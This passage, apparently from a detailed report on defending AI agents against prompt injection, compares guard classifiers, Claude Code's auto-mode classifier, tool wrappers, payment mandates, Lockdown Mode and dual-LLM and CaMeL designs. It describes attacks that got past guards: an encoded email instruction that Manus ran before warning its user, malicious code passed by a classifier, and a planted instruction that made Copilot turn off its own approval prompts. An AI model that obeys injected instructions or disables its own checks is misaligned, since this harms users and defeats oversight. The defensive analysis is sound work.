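With PromptGuard, the agent completed far fewer tasks, and more than half of the attacks that would have worked still did. PIGuard did much better in this study, with attack success rates of 6% and 8%, but adaptive attacks in Nasr and colleagues' study beat it in 71% of cases. The two studies used different agents and test cases, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but those differences probably don't explain such a large gap.

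Wang and colleagues tested AgentWatcher with adaptive attacks, but only on a dataset where the model completes code and has no tools. Two attack programs, PAIR and TAP, revised each injection after seeing how the model and the guard had responded. PAIR succeeded 6% of the time and TAP 8%, compared with 55% and 60% without the guard. In four other tests, the injection came with a fixed message meant to mislead the guard, and 3–9% of these attacks succeeded. Ordinary fixed attacks on the same dataset succeeded 2–3% of the time.

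This result is far better than the detectors' and is some evidence that a guard that reasons is harder to fool. But PAIR and TAP are general-purpose programs, and Nasr and colleagues found that such attacks are often much weaker than ones built for a particular defence. We know of no test of AgentWatcher with Nasr and colleagues' search attack or with human participants. Wang and colleagues say that building a defence that withstands strong adaptive attacks remains very hard. The comparison also includes two other LLM guards, PromptArmor and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, but only with fixed attacks.

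AgentWatcher's rules create a different weakness. If the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, the rules require the guard to treat instructions in that email as harmless. Without this exemption, the guard would block a lot of legitimate work, but the exemption also covers an attacker who breaks into Alice's account. An invoice sent from the printer's real mail account poses the same problem.

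The rules can also make the guard too strict. In one case from AgentDyn, another benchmark, the user wanted to buy a set of pencils, and the agent found an email in which Alice asked for a light bulb and gave her own login to pay for it. AgentWatcher flagged the email, although the benchmark counts it as harmless. This wasn't clearly a mistake, because the user hadn't asked for a light bulb.

AgentWatcher took 8.2 seconds per check on one high-end graphics processor. Checking every call would add almost 14 minutes to a task with 100 tool calls, so Wang and colleagues recommend running it only before risky actions.

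### From error rates to risks

The risk that remains after adding a guard depends on the guard's error rates, how common attacks are, how often the attacker tries, and whether the guard fails on the same attacks as the agent.

Suppose that a firm receives 10,000 emails, 10 of them hostile, and that its guard detects 95% of hostile emails and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. On average it flags 9.5 hostile emails and about 100 honest ones, so the share of flagged emails that are hostile is

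9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 8.7%.

About eleven in twelve flagged emails are harmless, so a person who checks them may soon stop looking closely. Better detection would hardly change this. Even if the guard caught all ten hostile emails, only 9.1% of the flagged emails would be hostile. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to below 0.1% for that share to reach half.

Now suppose that an attacker sends 50 hostile emails to the same firm. If the guard misses each one with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one is

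1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

This is the chance that an injection gets past the guard. For a theft to happen, the agent must also comply with it. If the agent complies with 1% of injections and the guard misses 5% of those, each attempt has a 0.05% chance of success, and an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once. But if the guard misses every injection that works on the agent, that chance rises to almost 40%.

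How much a second guard helps depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. If two guards each miss 5% of attacks and their misses are independent, 0.25% of attacks get past both. If the second guard instead misses half of the attacks that the first one missed, 2.5% get past both. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets past both guards is about 12% in the first case and 72% in the second.

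In Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, the testers and Claude Code's classifier judged the same dangerous commands, so the test provides real data on such overlap. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 937 commands and the testers blocked 143, and that the classifier missed only 6 of the 143 that the testers blocked. The table is derived from these figures.

| | Commands | Of these, refused by a person |
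|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked the command | 937 | 137 (15%) |
| Classifier missed the command | 116 | 6 (5%) |

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so a human check after the classifier would still have missed 110. If people and the classifier had failed independently, people would have caught about 16. The testers were inattentive, and a careful reviewer would surely have done better, but the commands the classifier missed also seem to have been harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

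### Claude Code's auto mode

The best-documented guard in wide use is the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which approves actions in place of the user. In March 2026, Anthropic tested it on three sets of actions. The table compares the classifier's fast first stage alone with the full check, which adds a slower second stage.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
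| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | Blocks a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Allows a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Allows a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Anthropic accepts this because an agent that was often stopped by false alarms would be of little use. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that sends 100 harmless actions to the classifier has a 33% chance of at least one wrong block if the errors are independent. After a wrong block, the agent usually needs only one retry.

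Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which the classifier allowed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic says auto mode is a big improvement for people who would otherwise let the agent run without checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from an outside test, in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions in 128 scenarios about managing software systems. The testers deliberately made the user's permission ambiguous, so the figure doesn't measure everyday use. Many of the actions were edits to files inside the user's project, which the classifier never checks. A low miss rate for the classifier therefore doesn't account for every harmful action the agent can take.

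These error rates now affect many people who never chose auto mode. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, and in late October announced the same change for most Claude apps. It argues that people had largely stopped reading permission requests, since users approve 97% of them. The paid testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

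Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This supports the change, but it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would provide, because users chose their own mode, people who use auto mode may give their agents different work, and a model graded the harm.

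### Mistakes and attackers

Willison distinguishes two problems that auto mode is meant to solve. An agent can do damage by accident, for example by deleting the wrong files, or because someone has planted instructions. He worries more about planted instructions, and a given miss rate is much less reassuring against them.

The classifier will probably miss a similar share of the agent's mistakes from month to month, because those mistakes don't change in response to it. If it misses 17% of them, the user will have about 83% fewer accidents of this kind than without it. An attacker, however, looks for actions that the classifier misses, and once he finds one, he can use it on many people.

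The 5.7% miss rate for data theft is less reliable than the 17% miss rate for mistakes, which was measured on real mistakes of a kind that will recur. The data theft attempts were synthetic. Many were disguised, but Anthropic doesn't report revising them after the classifier blocked them. An attacker who revises blocked attempts will probably succeed more often.

Anthropic has since paid for two outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to find where the classifier fails. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the user's environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence that the change helped with new attacks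 too, but Apollo apparently wrote the second set without seeing how the new classifier responded, since Anthropic doesn't describe any later revision.

The other test, by Trajectory Labs, covered 72 injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have titled its post "defeating the lethal trifecta".

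The test provides very little evidence about how well the guards work, because the models resisted almost every attack without them. When Trajectory Labs turned off the permission checks, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, that left the guards only about two attacks in 2,160 to stop. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not against auto mode.

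Even for these attacks, a result of zero leaves some uncertainty. By a common rule of thumb, if none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, which is 0.4% for 720 attempts. But the ten attempts at each scenario are not independent. If they always had the same outcome, the test would amount to 72 attempts, and the limit would be about 4%.

The same test is more informative about Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time when the model had full access and 5.8% of the time in Auto-review, Codex's counterpart to auto mode. Auto-review therefore seems to have stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have worked, although nobody had designed the attacks to get past it. Anthropic paid for this comparison with a competitor, and notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. The test left out the safeguards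 in both companies' browser extensions.

Willison wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and pointed out that the classifier still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. He also didn't see how any version of auto mode could detect a malicious software package if installing it looked like a normal step in the user's task.

Willison had raised a related objection in March. Auto mode's default rules let the agent install packages that the user's project already lists, and a project often accepts whatever version is newest. If an attacker takes over one of those packages, he argued, the agent will install the malicious version without warning. The attack requires no prompt injection, and installing the package is what the user wanted.

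Willison reports Rehberger's claim that his attack, which got malicious code past the classifier, works 80% of the time. According to Crosley, Rehberger's samples were small, and his attack was not among Trajectory Labs' scenarios, so his result doesn't contradict the zero result. It does show that testing a fixed set of scenarios reveals little about attacks invented later. Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a security flaw. It described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and said that the real protection comes from isolating the agent and controlling its network access.

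### A warning that came too late

A guard can also recognise an attack but fail to stop it. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a test of Manus, an agent that people can connect to Gmail. Researchers at Salt Labs sent an email with a hidden instruction, and Manus told its user that the email was malicious. But the researchers noticed that Manus had already started to follow the instruction, and had stopped only because a security check recognised the danger.

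They then tried several ways of disguising the instruction until they found an encoding that the check did not recognise in time. Manus decoded the text, ran it as a program on its server, and only then warned the user. The program was harmless, but a criminal could have sent a harmful one. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which rewards people who report security problems, and says the attack no longer works.

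A test that counted only whether Manus warned its user would have scored both emails as successes for the guard. The detection rates in this section are therefore useful only if the guard judges an action before it runs. In Claude Code, the classifier does this, but the probe only adds a warning to what the agent reads, and the agent may ignore it.

Salt Labs tested one product and gives no success rate, so its result doesn't show how common such flaws are. But many people could be exposed to them. In a survey by the security company Menlo, cited by TechRadar, 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to their financial accounts. Salt Labs concludes that checks on prompts and model behaviour are necessary but not enough, and that developers also have to secure what an agent does with the tools and systems it can reach.

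## Restricting what the agent's tools can do

Salt Labs' advice to secure the agent's tools makes sense if an attacker will sometimes fool the model, because the ordinary software around the model can still protect the user by blocking the harmful action. A rule in code that allows payments only to ten known accounts will reject any other, however persuasive the attacker's email. Developers put such rules in a tool wrapper, a small program that sits between the agent and a service and exposes only a few limited operations. A wrapper can have bugs, as EchoLeak showed for Copilot's link filter, but programmers can fix a bug permanently once they know about it.

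### One call through a tool wrapper

Suppose the firm in the invoice example puts a wrapper between its agent and the bank. The bank's own interface can send any amount to any account, but the wrapper offers only one operation, paying an approved supplier. A payment goes as follows:

1. The model writes a tool call with a supplier's name, an amount and an invoice number. The call has no field for an account number.
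2. The wrapper checks that it offers the requested operation. It rejects anything else, such as a request to add a supplier.
3. It looks up the supplier's account number in a list that only the firm's staff can edit.
4. It compares the amount with the limit for one payment and with what remains of the month's budget, and it counts the payments already made that month.
5. If every check passes, it adds the bank credential and sends the request to the bank.
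6. It records the payment and returns "paid" or "refused" to the model.

If a credential is never in the model's context, a prompt injection can't make the model reveal it. A developer called buremba, who described his setup on the forum Hacker News in February 2026, uses a gateway to keep credentials out of the context. His agent's requests contain a placeholder, which the gateway replaces with the real credential only after checking that the action is allowed.

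The wrapper achieves very little if the agent has another route to the bank, such as a bank login that the firm has left in the agent's browser. Every request has to pass through the checks, a requirement that security engineers call complete mediation.

### Wrappers for email, payments and accounts

An email wrapper can let the agent search, read and save drafts but leave sending to the user. buremba recommends drafts because he thinks agents should by default take only actions the user can recover from. Another commenter, fnord77, objected that most mail providers don't offer a permission that excludes sending, so an agent that can read mail can also send it. Even if that is true, the wrapper can withhold the full credential from the agent and give it no way to send. A third commenter suggested mailto links, which open a finished draft in the user's mail program.

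A draft can still leak data if the mail program loads external images when the user opens it, as in the Copilot Cowork case. Saving drafts as plain text prevents this.

An assistant that answers mail unattended could instead send only to people the user has written to before. Code can build the list of allowed recipients from the sent folder, leaving out anything the agent sent. A stranger then can't receive stolen mail, but an attacker who controls a known correspondent's account still can. The wrapper should also hold back password-reset messages and login codes, since these give access to other accounts.

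For payments, the wrapper can combine a list of approved payees, a spending cap and a single-use token. The token is a payment credential that works once, for a set amount and one seller, so a thief who copies it can't spend the money elsewhere.

For other accounts, the user can give the agent its own credential that allows only a few actions and expires soon. An agent that tracks parcels, for example, needs to read the order history but not to change the delivery address. If something goes wrong, the user can cancel that credential without changing their own password. buremba applies a similar time limit to websites. His agent reaches the network only through a proxy, a program that forwards requests to approved domains, and he allows other domains for five minutes at a time.

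### What each rule would save in the invoice example

Let *A* be the balance of the firm's account, *c* the cap on one payment, *k* the number of payments the wrapper allows in a month and *B* the monthly budget. If the agent can pay anyone, the most an attacker can take in a month is

min(*A*, *B*, *k* × *c*).

Suppose the firm has 60,000 euros in its account and sets a cap of 5,000 euros, a limit of eight payments a month and a budget of 15,000 euros. The table shows the most the firm could lose in one month under different rules, assuming the attacker controls the agent completely but no approved supplier is dishonest.

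| Rule | Most the attacker can take | Does the false 4,800-euro invoice succeed? | Most that could go to real suppliers by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 | Yes | 60,000 |
| Cap on each payment | 60,000, in 12 payments | Yes | 60,000 |
| Cap and eight payments a month | 40,000 | Yes | 40,000 |
| Cap and monthly budget | 15,000 | Yes | 15,000 |
| Approved account numbers only | 0 | No | 60,000 |
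| Approved account numbers, cap and budget | 0 | No | 15,000 |
| Single-use token for 4,800 euros to the printer | 0 | No | 4,800 |

Caps and budgets limit how much can be lost, but they don't stop the false invoice, because they have to allow the printer's genuine bill, which is just as large. Only the rules about the payee stop this attack. Money sent to a real supplier by mistake is also usually easier to recover than money sent to an attacker.

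The zeros depend on who can edit the approved list. In the original example, the agent could change supplier records, so a list drawn from those records would not have protected the firm. If only staff can edit the list, the attacker has to deceive them instead. A clerk who believes the email about new bank details again puts up to 15,000 euros a month at risk. The firm still needs to phone the printer, but only when an account number changes.

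### Payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a proposed standard that would let sellers and payment companies make such checks. Google launched it in September 2025 and said more than 60 firms supported it, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards, as it announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*.

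AP2 relies on mandates, signed digital records of what the user has authorised. A checkout mandate covers the goods and a payment mandate covers the money. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes how both start as open mandates, which contain the user's limits, and become closed ones for a specific purchase. When the user is away, a purchase works roughly like this, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*:

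1. The agent drafts open mandates with limits on things like the sellers, the items and the amount.
2. A screen called the trusted surface shows the limits to the user, who confirms them, for example with a fingerprint. The software behind the screen then signs the mandates.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the seller signs a record of its contents and price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that exact purchase. A hash, a short code computed from the seller's record, ties them to it.
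5. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the closed payment mandate against every limit in the open one, and issues a payment token.
6. The seller checks the checkout mandate in the same way, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. It requires all these checks to run in deterministic code and forbids LLMs in the trusted surface. In one sample from the documentation, the agent buys a $199 pair of shoes under an open mandate that allows up to $200 at a single seller and expires after an hour. An attacker who took over this agent after the user signed could not pay himself unless he was the seller.

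An attacker has a better chance if they take over the agent before the user signs the limits, because the agent drafts them. The agent could propose a cap of $2,000 or add a seller, and the user would have to notice the change to prevent the loss. An agent could also reuse one mandate to approve several purchases. To prevent this, AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one. A hijacked agent may ignore this rule, so the companies that check mandates also need to record which ones agents have already used.

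For repeated payments, AP2 includes a total budget, and whoever checks it has to add up earlier payments. A mandate for up to 12 monthly payments of at most $100.50 would allow $1,206 in a year, which a budget could lower to $1,000. The documentation is inconsistent about units. It defines the limit on a single payment in cents, but one of its examples uses 100.50. A developer who mixed up cents and dollars could set a limit 100 times too high.

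AP2's initial version covers payments that the seller collects, such as card payments. Bank transfers are still on its roadmap, so AP2 would not yet help if the firm pays the printer by transfer.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode uses fixed rules, mainly to guard against data theft. With the mode on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so its browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). An attacker therefore can't steal data by getting ChatGPT to open a web address that contains it. The mode also turns off some features, including file downloads and agent mode (in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites), because OpenAI can't give strong guarantees for them.

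The mode greatly limits the kind of agent discussed here. On personal accounts, it blocks connected-app actions that conflict with its protections and makes ChatGPT's finance and shopping features unavailable, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. Someone who wants an agent to shop for them has to turn the mode off, which they can do for a single chat. At launch, OpenAI considered the mode unnecessary for most users.

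The mode doesn't change network access in Codex, and it doesn't automatically disable every app in workspaces that an employer manages. Administrators choose which apps and actions remain enabled, and OpenAI advises them to consider who can see the result of each action. OpenAI rates changes made through a trusted app as high risk if the administrator can't rule out that an attacker will see them. By this standard, letting an agent edit a document that outsiders can open is about as risky as letting it email them. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode prevents data theft, because attackers may find new techniques or use apps that remain enabled.

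### Withdrawing tools before the first untrusted text

Lockdown Mode keeps the same restrictions throughout a chat. A fence lets the agent start a task with more tools, then withdraws the risky ones by the time the agent first reads untrusted content. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. The email comes from an attacker and tells the agent to fetch a web address that contains the account number.

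Without a fence, the attacker's server receives the number. A fence prevents this with a monitor, which is code that allows or denies each request. The monitor withdraws the web tool when the agent reads the email, so if the model still tries to fetch the address, the monitor denies the request. Alice can still get her summary, because it doesn't require the web tool.

Dongol uses three versions of an agent to show why timing matters. Each version reads an email and a secret, and locks its sending tool at some point.

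| Order of steps | What an injection can send |
|---|---|
| Read the email, read the secret, lock | The secret, in the moment before the lock |
| Read the email, lock, read the secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
| Lock, read the email, read the secret | Nothing |

Locking the sending tool just before the agent reads a secret is too late, because the model may obey a malicious email at the step right after reading it, and an agent often has private data left over from earlier work. A similar problem arises when an agent handles emails in a loop. If the monitor restores the sending tool for the next email while the previous one is still in the model's input, the model could follow an injection in the previous email and use the tool. Before the monitor restores the tool, the loop has to start a fresh session that removes everything the model has retained from earlier untrusted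 text.

Restricting an agent's tools can make it useless for some tasks. If the user wants a reply to an email, the agent needs the sending tool after reading the email, so blocking that tool also blocks the reply.

### Security relative to a reference agent

To prove that restrictions on an agent's tools work, Dongol needed a definition of security that useful agents can meet. A classical definition, noninterference, requires that nothing the attacker receives depends on the user's private data. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests fails this test because its replies reveal when the user is free.

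Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent, which carries out the same plan under the same monitor but with a model that never obeys untrusted text. Take two runs, *r*₁ and *r*₂, that differ in the user's private data. Let *Act* be what the attacker writes and *Obs* what he sees. The runs leak the difference in the data if

*Act*(*r*₁) = *Act*(*r*₂) and *Obs*(*r*₁) ≠ *Obs*(*r*₂).

A real agent is relatively secure if the reference agent can leak every difference the real agent leaks. The attacker may write different text to the reference agent than to the real one, but must write the same text in both of the reference agent's runs.

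If an injection makes the calendar assistant send the user's calendar, the assistant still counts as secure, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar by asking for a meeting. If the injection also makes it send a password-reset code, it does not count as secure, because the reference agent would not send that code in response to any email.

An agent can satisfy the definition and still leak more than the reference agent. Suppose the reference agent tells the attacker whether he has guessed a secret correctly, and an injection makes the real agent send the whole secret. The real agent still satisfies the definition, because for any two possible secrets, some guess would let the attacker tell them apart using the reference agent. Dongol therefore also defines a stricter version, in which the attacker's input to the reference agent can't depend on the secret. The real agent in this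 example fails the stricter version.

Dongol's main theorem concerns a monitor that, as soon as the agent reads untrusted data, permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. Any plan is relatively secure under this monitor, even in the stricter sense. The theorem holds even for a model that obeys any text the attacker chooses, provided that each injection triggers only one tool call and that the moments at which the model obeys are fixed in advance. Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, checked the result.

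A monitor that denies every request also passes, because the real agent and the reference agent then both do nothing. So the theorem has to be paired with a test of whether the agent can still finish its work.

The theorem also doesn't apply to most of the agents described so far. It requires the plan to be complete before the agent reads anything untrusted, but Codex and similar agents choose each call as they go, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. It excludes tools that let an attacker see a query and choose the answer, such as a search engine the attacker runs. It also assumes that the attacker can't see when the monitor refuses a request, and that displaying an answer to the user doesn't load an external image.

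### Wrongful actions

The first paper covers only leaks, but *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the comparison to wrongful actions. An agent has relative integrity if an attacker can only make it take sequences of actions that the reference agent could also have taken, given the same trusted inputs.

In his example, a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. An injection that adds a payment of £1,000 to Mallory violates relative integrity, since no invoice causes the reference agent to make two payments. An injection that changes the payee to Mallory does not violate it, because an invoice naming Mallory would have had the same effect.

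An agent whose plan is to pay whatever account an invoice names would meet this standard even if it paid the false printer's invoice. The firm has to correct that fault in the plan, for instance by adding the check against approved account numbers. The agent's change to the supplier records would not meet the standard, because paying a bill doesn't involve editing them.

Dongol also models a case from AgentDojo's banking suite, in which a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well. A fence around the payment tool blocks both payments. A list of the user's known billers blocks only the one to the attacker, though an injection could still make the agent pay a listed biller twice. The list is the better choice for an agent that pays bills.

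The next table gives Dongol's results for some common defences. The results apply to small model agents, and most apply to one modelled attack. "Extra" means beyond what the reference agent could leak or do.

| Defence | Prevents extra leaks | Prevents extra actions | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence at the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes | The tool is gone before the model can obey |
| Limit of one message, used before reading | Yes | Yes | No message is left for the injection |
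| Limit of one message, used after reading | No | No | The injection can use it first |
| List of permitted web addresses | Yes | No | The agent can still fetch a permitted page that the task didn't require |
| A second email has to repeat the request | Yes | No | The agent can send the same reply twice |
| User approves the tool | No | No | The injection can use the approval for its own message |
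| User approves the exact message | Yes | Yes | Only that message can go out |

An attack can also pass both comparisons and still be serious. Tensor Trust is an online game in which players protect an account with a prompt and a secret password, and a model decides who gets in. In recorded games, a single 18-character input opened 43 accounts that used 36 different passwords. Dongol placed an invented private record behind each account and replayed the model's answers. The leaks and the actions, taken separately, each matched something the reference agent could do. But no single input to the reference agent would have opened all 43 accounts, so the attack fails his stricter combined test, relative robustness. When ordinary code compared the input with the stored password, the attack failed and the correct passwords still worked, which is why code should check passwords instead of a model.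 Dongol selected the 43 accounts because the attack worked on them, so they don't show how common the weakness is.

### Secrets in permitted requests

In the discussion with buremba, one commenter wanted an agent that browses using only GET requests, which browsers use to fetch pages. Others replied that a GET request can leak a secret in its URL, as EchoLeak's image requests did. A wrapper that approves whole domains still allows such leaks through any approved domain whose server logs an attacker can read.

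Approving only exact addresses leaves an attacker much less room to leak data, but doesn't prevent it entirely. Dongol describes an agent that may fetch only a newsletter. An attacker injects an instruction to fetch the newsletter if a secret bit is 0 and a forbidden page if it is 1. The monitor blocks the forbidden request, so an attacker who can tell whether the newsletter request went out learns the bit. The list of permitted addresses in the table passed only because the modelled attacks didn't include this one.

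Such a leak is slow. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so the attacker needs 14 of these bits to identify it (2¹³ is only 8,192). If the wrapper allows five such requests, the attacker can distinguish at most 32 groups of codes, which leaves about 300 codes to try on average. The wrapper can close this channel completely by fetching the newsletter on a fixed schedule and giving the agent a stored copy, much as Lockdown Mode does.

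### Many small payments

An attacker can also stay below a cap on individual payments. The fraudulent page that Zscaler found asked for only three dollars. If an agent may pay any seller up to $5 without asking, ten times a day, an attacker could take $50 a day, or $1,500 in 30 days. A monthly budget of $20 would limit the loss to $20 a month, which most users could tolerate.

A budget does less to discourage the attacker, who can take three dollars from each of 100,000 users and collect $300,000. Individual users might not notice. A list of approved sellers would prevent this, but an agent that shops around has to pay new sellers. For such agents, payment companies probably have to detect the pattern across many accounts.

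### Shells, browsers and settings files

Narrow tools offer little protection if the agent also has a general one. With a shell, which runs any command, an agent can read files and contact servers without using the narrow email or payment tools. fnord77 reported that OpenClaw had found his browser cookies, files that keep a user logged in. He had run it on a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from his own, so the cookies were unimportant.

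For these agents, the developer has to put the restrictions around the whole machine. Another commenter took buremba's advice to keep secrets from agents to mean that users shouldn't store secrets in any files the agent can access. The machine's network traffic also has to go through a proxy that the agent can't change, and the browser needs a separate profile without saved logins. These restrictions make a general agent much safer, but less useful for the errands people want it to run.

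An agent that can edit its own settings may remove its restrictions. GitHub Copilot's coding agent asked the user for approval before running commands but could edit project files without asking. One of these files contained a setting that could turn off the approval requests. A flaw made public in August 2025 allowed an instruction in a source file to make the agent change this setting and then run a command without asking.

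Dongol proves that two fixes work in his model of this attack. In the first, the monitor withdraws the agent's ability to edit the settings before the agent reads untrusted files, and also turns the questions back on. In the second, the developer keeps the settings permanently out of the agent's reach. Microsoft's editor VS Code now asks the user before the agent edits the settings files, which is closer to the second fix but depends on the user's answer.

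### Approval by habit

Many of these designs leave the hardest cases to a person, and people often approve without reading. Late in a session, the paid testers in Anthropic's study refused only 5% of dangerous requests. At that rate, if approval is the only barrier, 95% of the attacks that reach it succeed. People may look more carefully at payments from their own account.

People will probably check requests more carefully if the agent asks for approval less often. If the firm pays 40 bills a month and the agent asks about each one, a clerk will probably soon approve them without checking. If the wrapper pays approved suppliers within the budget and asks only about new account numbers, the clerk may see one or two questions a month and have time to phone the supplier.

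Approval is also safer when it covers a specific message rather than whichever message comes next. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, but her approval only permits the next message. The model obeys an injection just before the reply goes out, so a message with her private data is sent and the monitor blocks her real reply. If she approves the exact recipient and text, the monitor denies the injected message unless it is identical to her reply. An attacker who can time the messages may then learn whether the private data equals the reply, but this rarely reveals much.

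Software should also fill in the approval screen directly from the pending tool call. If the model writes the description, a prompt injection can make a payment to a stranger look like the printer's usual bill. AP2 addresses this by banning LLMs from the trusted surface, but this only helps if the person reads the screen.

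## Keeping untrusted text away from the agent's decisions

A person who has to approve every payment may stop reading the requests, and taking away the agent's payment tool blocks legitimate payments too. Another approach lets the agent keep its tools but never shows untrusted text to the model that plans and calls them. Willison proposed a design of this kind in April 2023, which he called the dual-LLM pattern. In his design, a second model with no tools reads the untrusted text.

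### How the two models share a task

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe a version with a third part, the orchestrator, which is ordinary software. It stores untrusted text in variables and tells the planning model only their names. Suppose the clerk in the invoice example asks the agent to pay the printer's latest bill:

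1. The planning model reads the request and asks for the printer's latest email.
2. The orchestrator fetches the email, stores it as EMAIL, and tells the planning model only that EMAIL now exists.
3. The planning model asks for the amount and the account number in EMAIL.
4. The orchestrator passes the email to the other model, known as the quarantined model, and stores its answers as AMOUNT and ACCOUNT.
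5. The planning model calls the payment tool with AMOUNT and ACCOUNT.
6. The orchestrator replaces the two names with the stored values and makes the payment.

The quarantined model may well obey the white text in the false invoice, but it can only write an answer. In the original attack, the agent also replaced the printer's account number in the firm's records. With this pattern, the planning model never sees the note about the new account, so nothing prompts it to edit the records. The pattern protects the control flow, meaning which actions happen and in what order.

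It doesn't protect the data flow, meaning which values end up in those actions. Even a quarantined model that ignores the white text would copy the attacker's number from the invoice into ACCOUNT, and the firm would still lose 4,800 euros.

### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they describe six patterns that each limit what an agent can do. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

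| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if it is in the user's own request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the contents of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make that answer wrong |
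| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted text only through variables | Change the values of the variables |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the quarantined model | Change the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the action chosen before the deletion |

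The catalogue covers plan-then-execute, dual-LLM and code-then-execute designs for an email and calendar assistant. If a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, a planted calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can change the schedule that the boss receives.

The map-reduce pattern limits an attacker more. In the catalogue's example, an agent looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause the model to count it as an invoice, but the attacker could do the same with a file that looked like one.

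### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, combines a plan written as code with checks on the data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, who built an extension of it, describe how it works. For the printer's bill, the planning model might write:

```
email = latest_email(sender="printer")
bill = ask_quarantined_model("amount and account number", email)
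pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

The plan is a program in a restricted form of Python, without features such as open-ended loops. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It attaches two labels to every value. "Sources" records where the value came from, and "Readers" records who may see it. When the quarantined model extracts an account number from an email, the interpreter labels the number with the email as its source.

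Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy check, a short function that receives the call, its arguments and their labels. The function allows or denies the call and gives a reason. One of CaMeL's policies for AgentDojo allows a password change only if the new password came from a trusted source. Other policies can use the Readers label to stop the agent from emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

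A tool wrapper can check that an account number is on a list, but it usually can't determine where the agent got the number. Claude Code's classifier has the same difficulty. CaMeL tracks the origin of every value because its interpreter handles the value from the start. These origin labels can differ within one record. In a calendar event, for example, the description may count as trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if someone else did.

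### FIDES and information-flow control

Security researchers have long labeled data to restrict where it may go, a method called information-flow control. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applied it to agents in FIDES, a system built at Microsoft. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) lists CaMeL and FIDES as implementations of the dual-LLM pattern. CaMeL writes the whole plan at the start, whereas FIDES chooses one tool call at a time and can use the trusted parts of earlier results.

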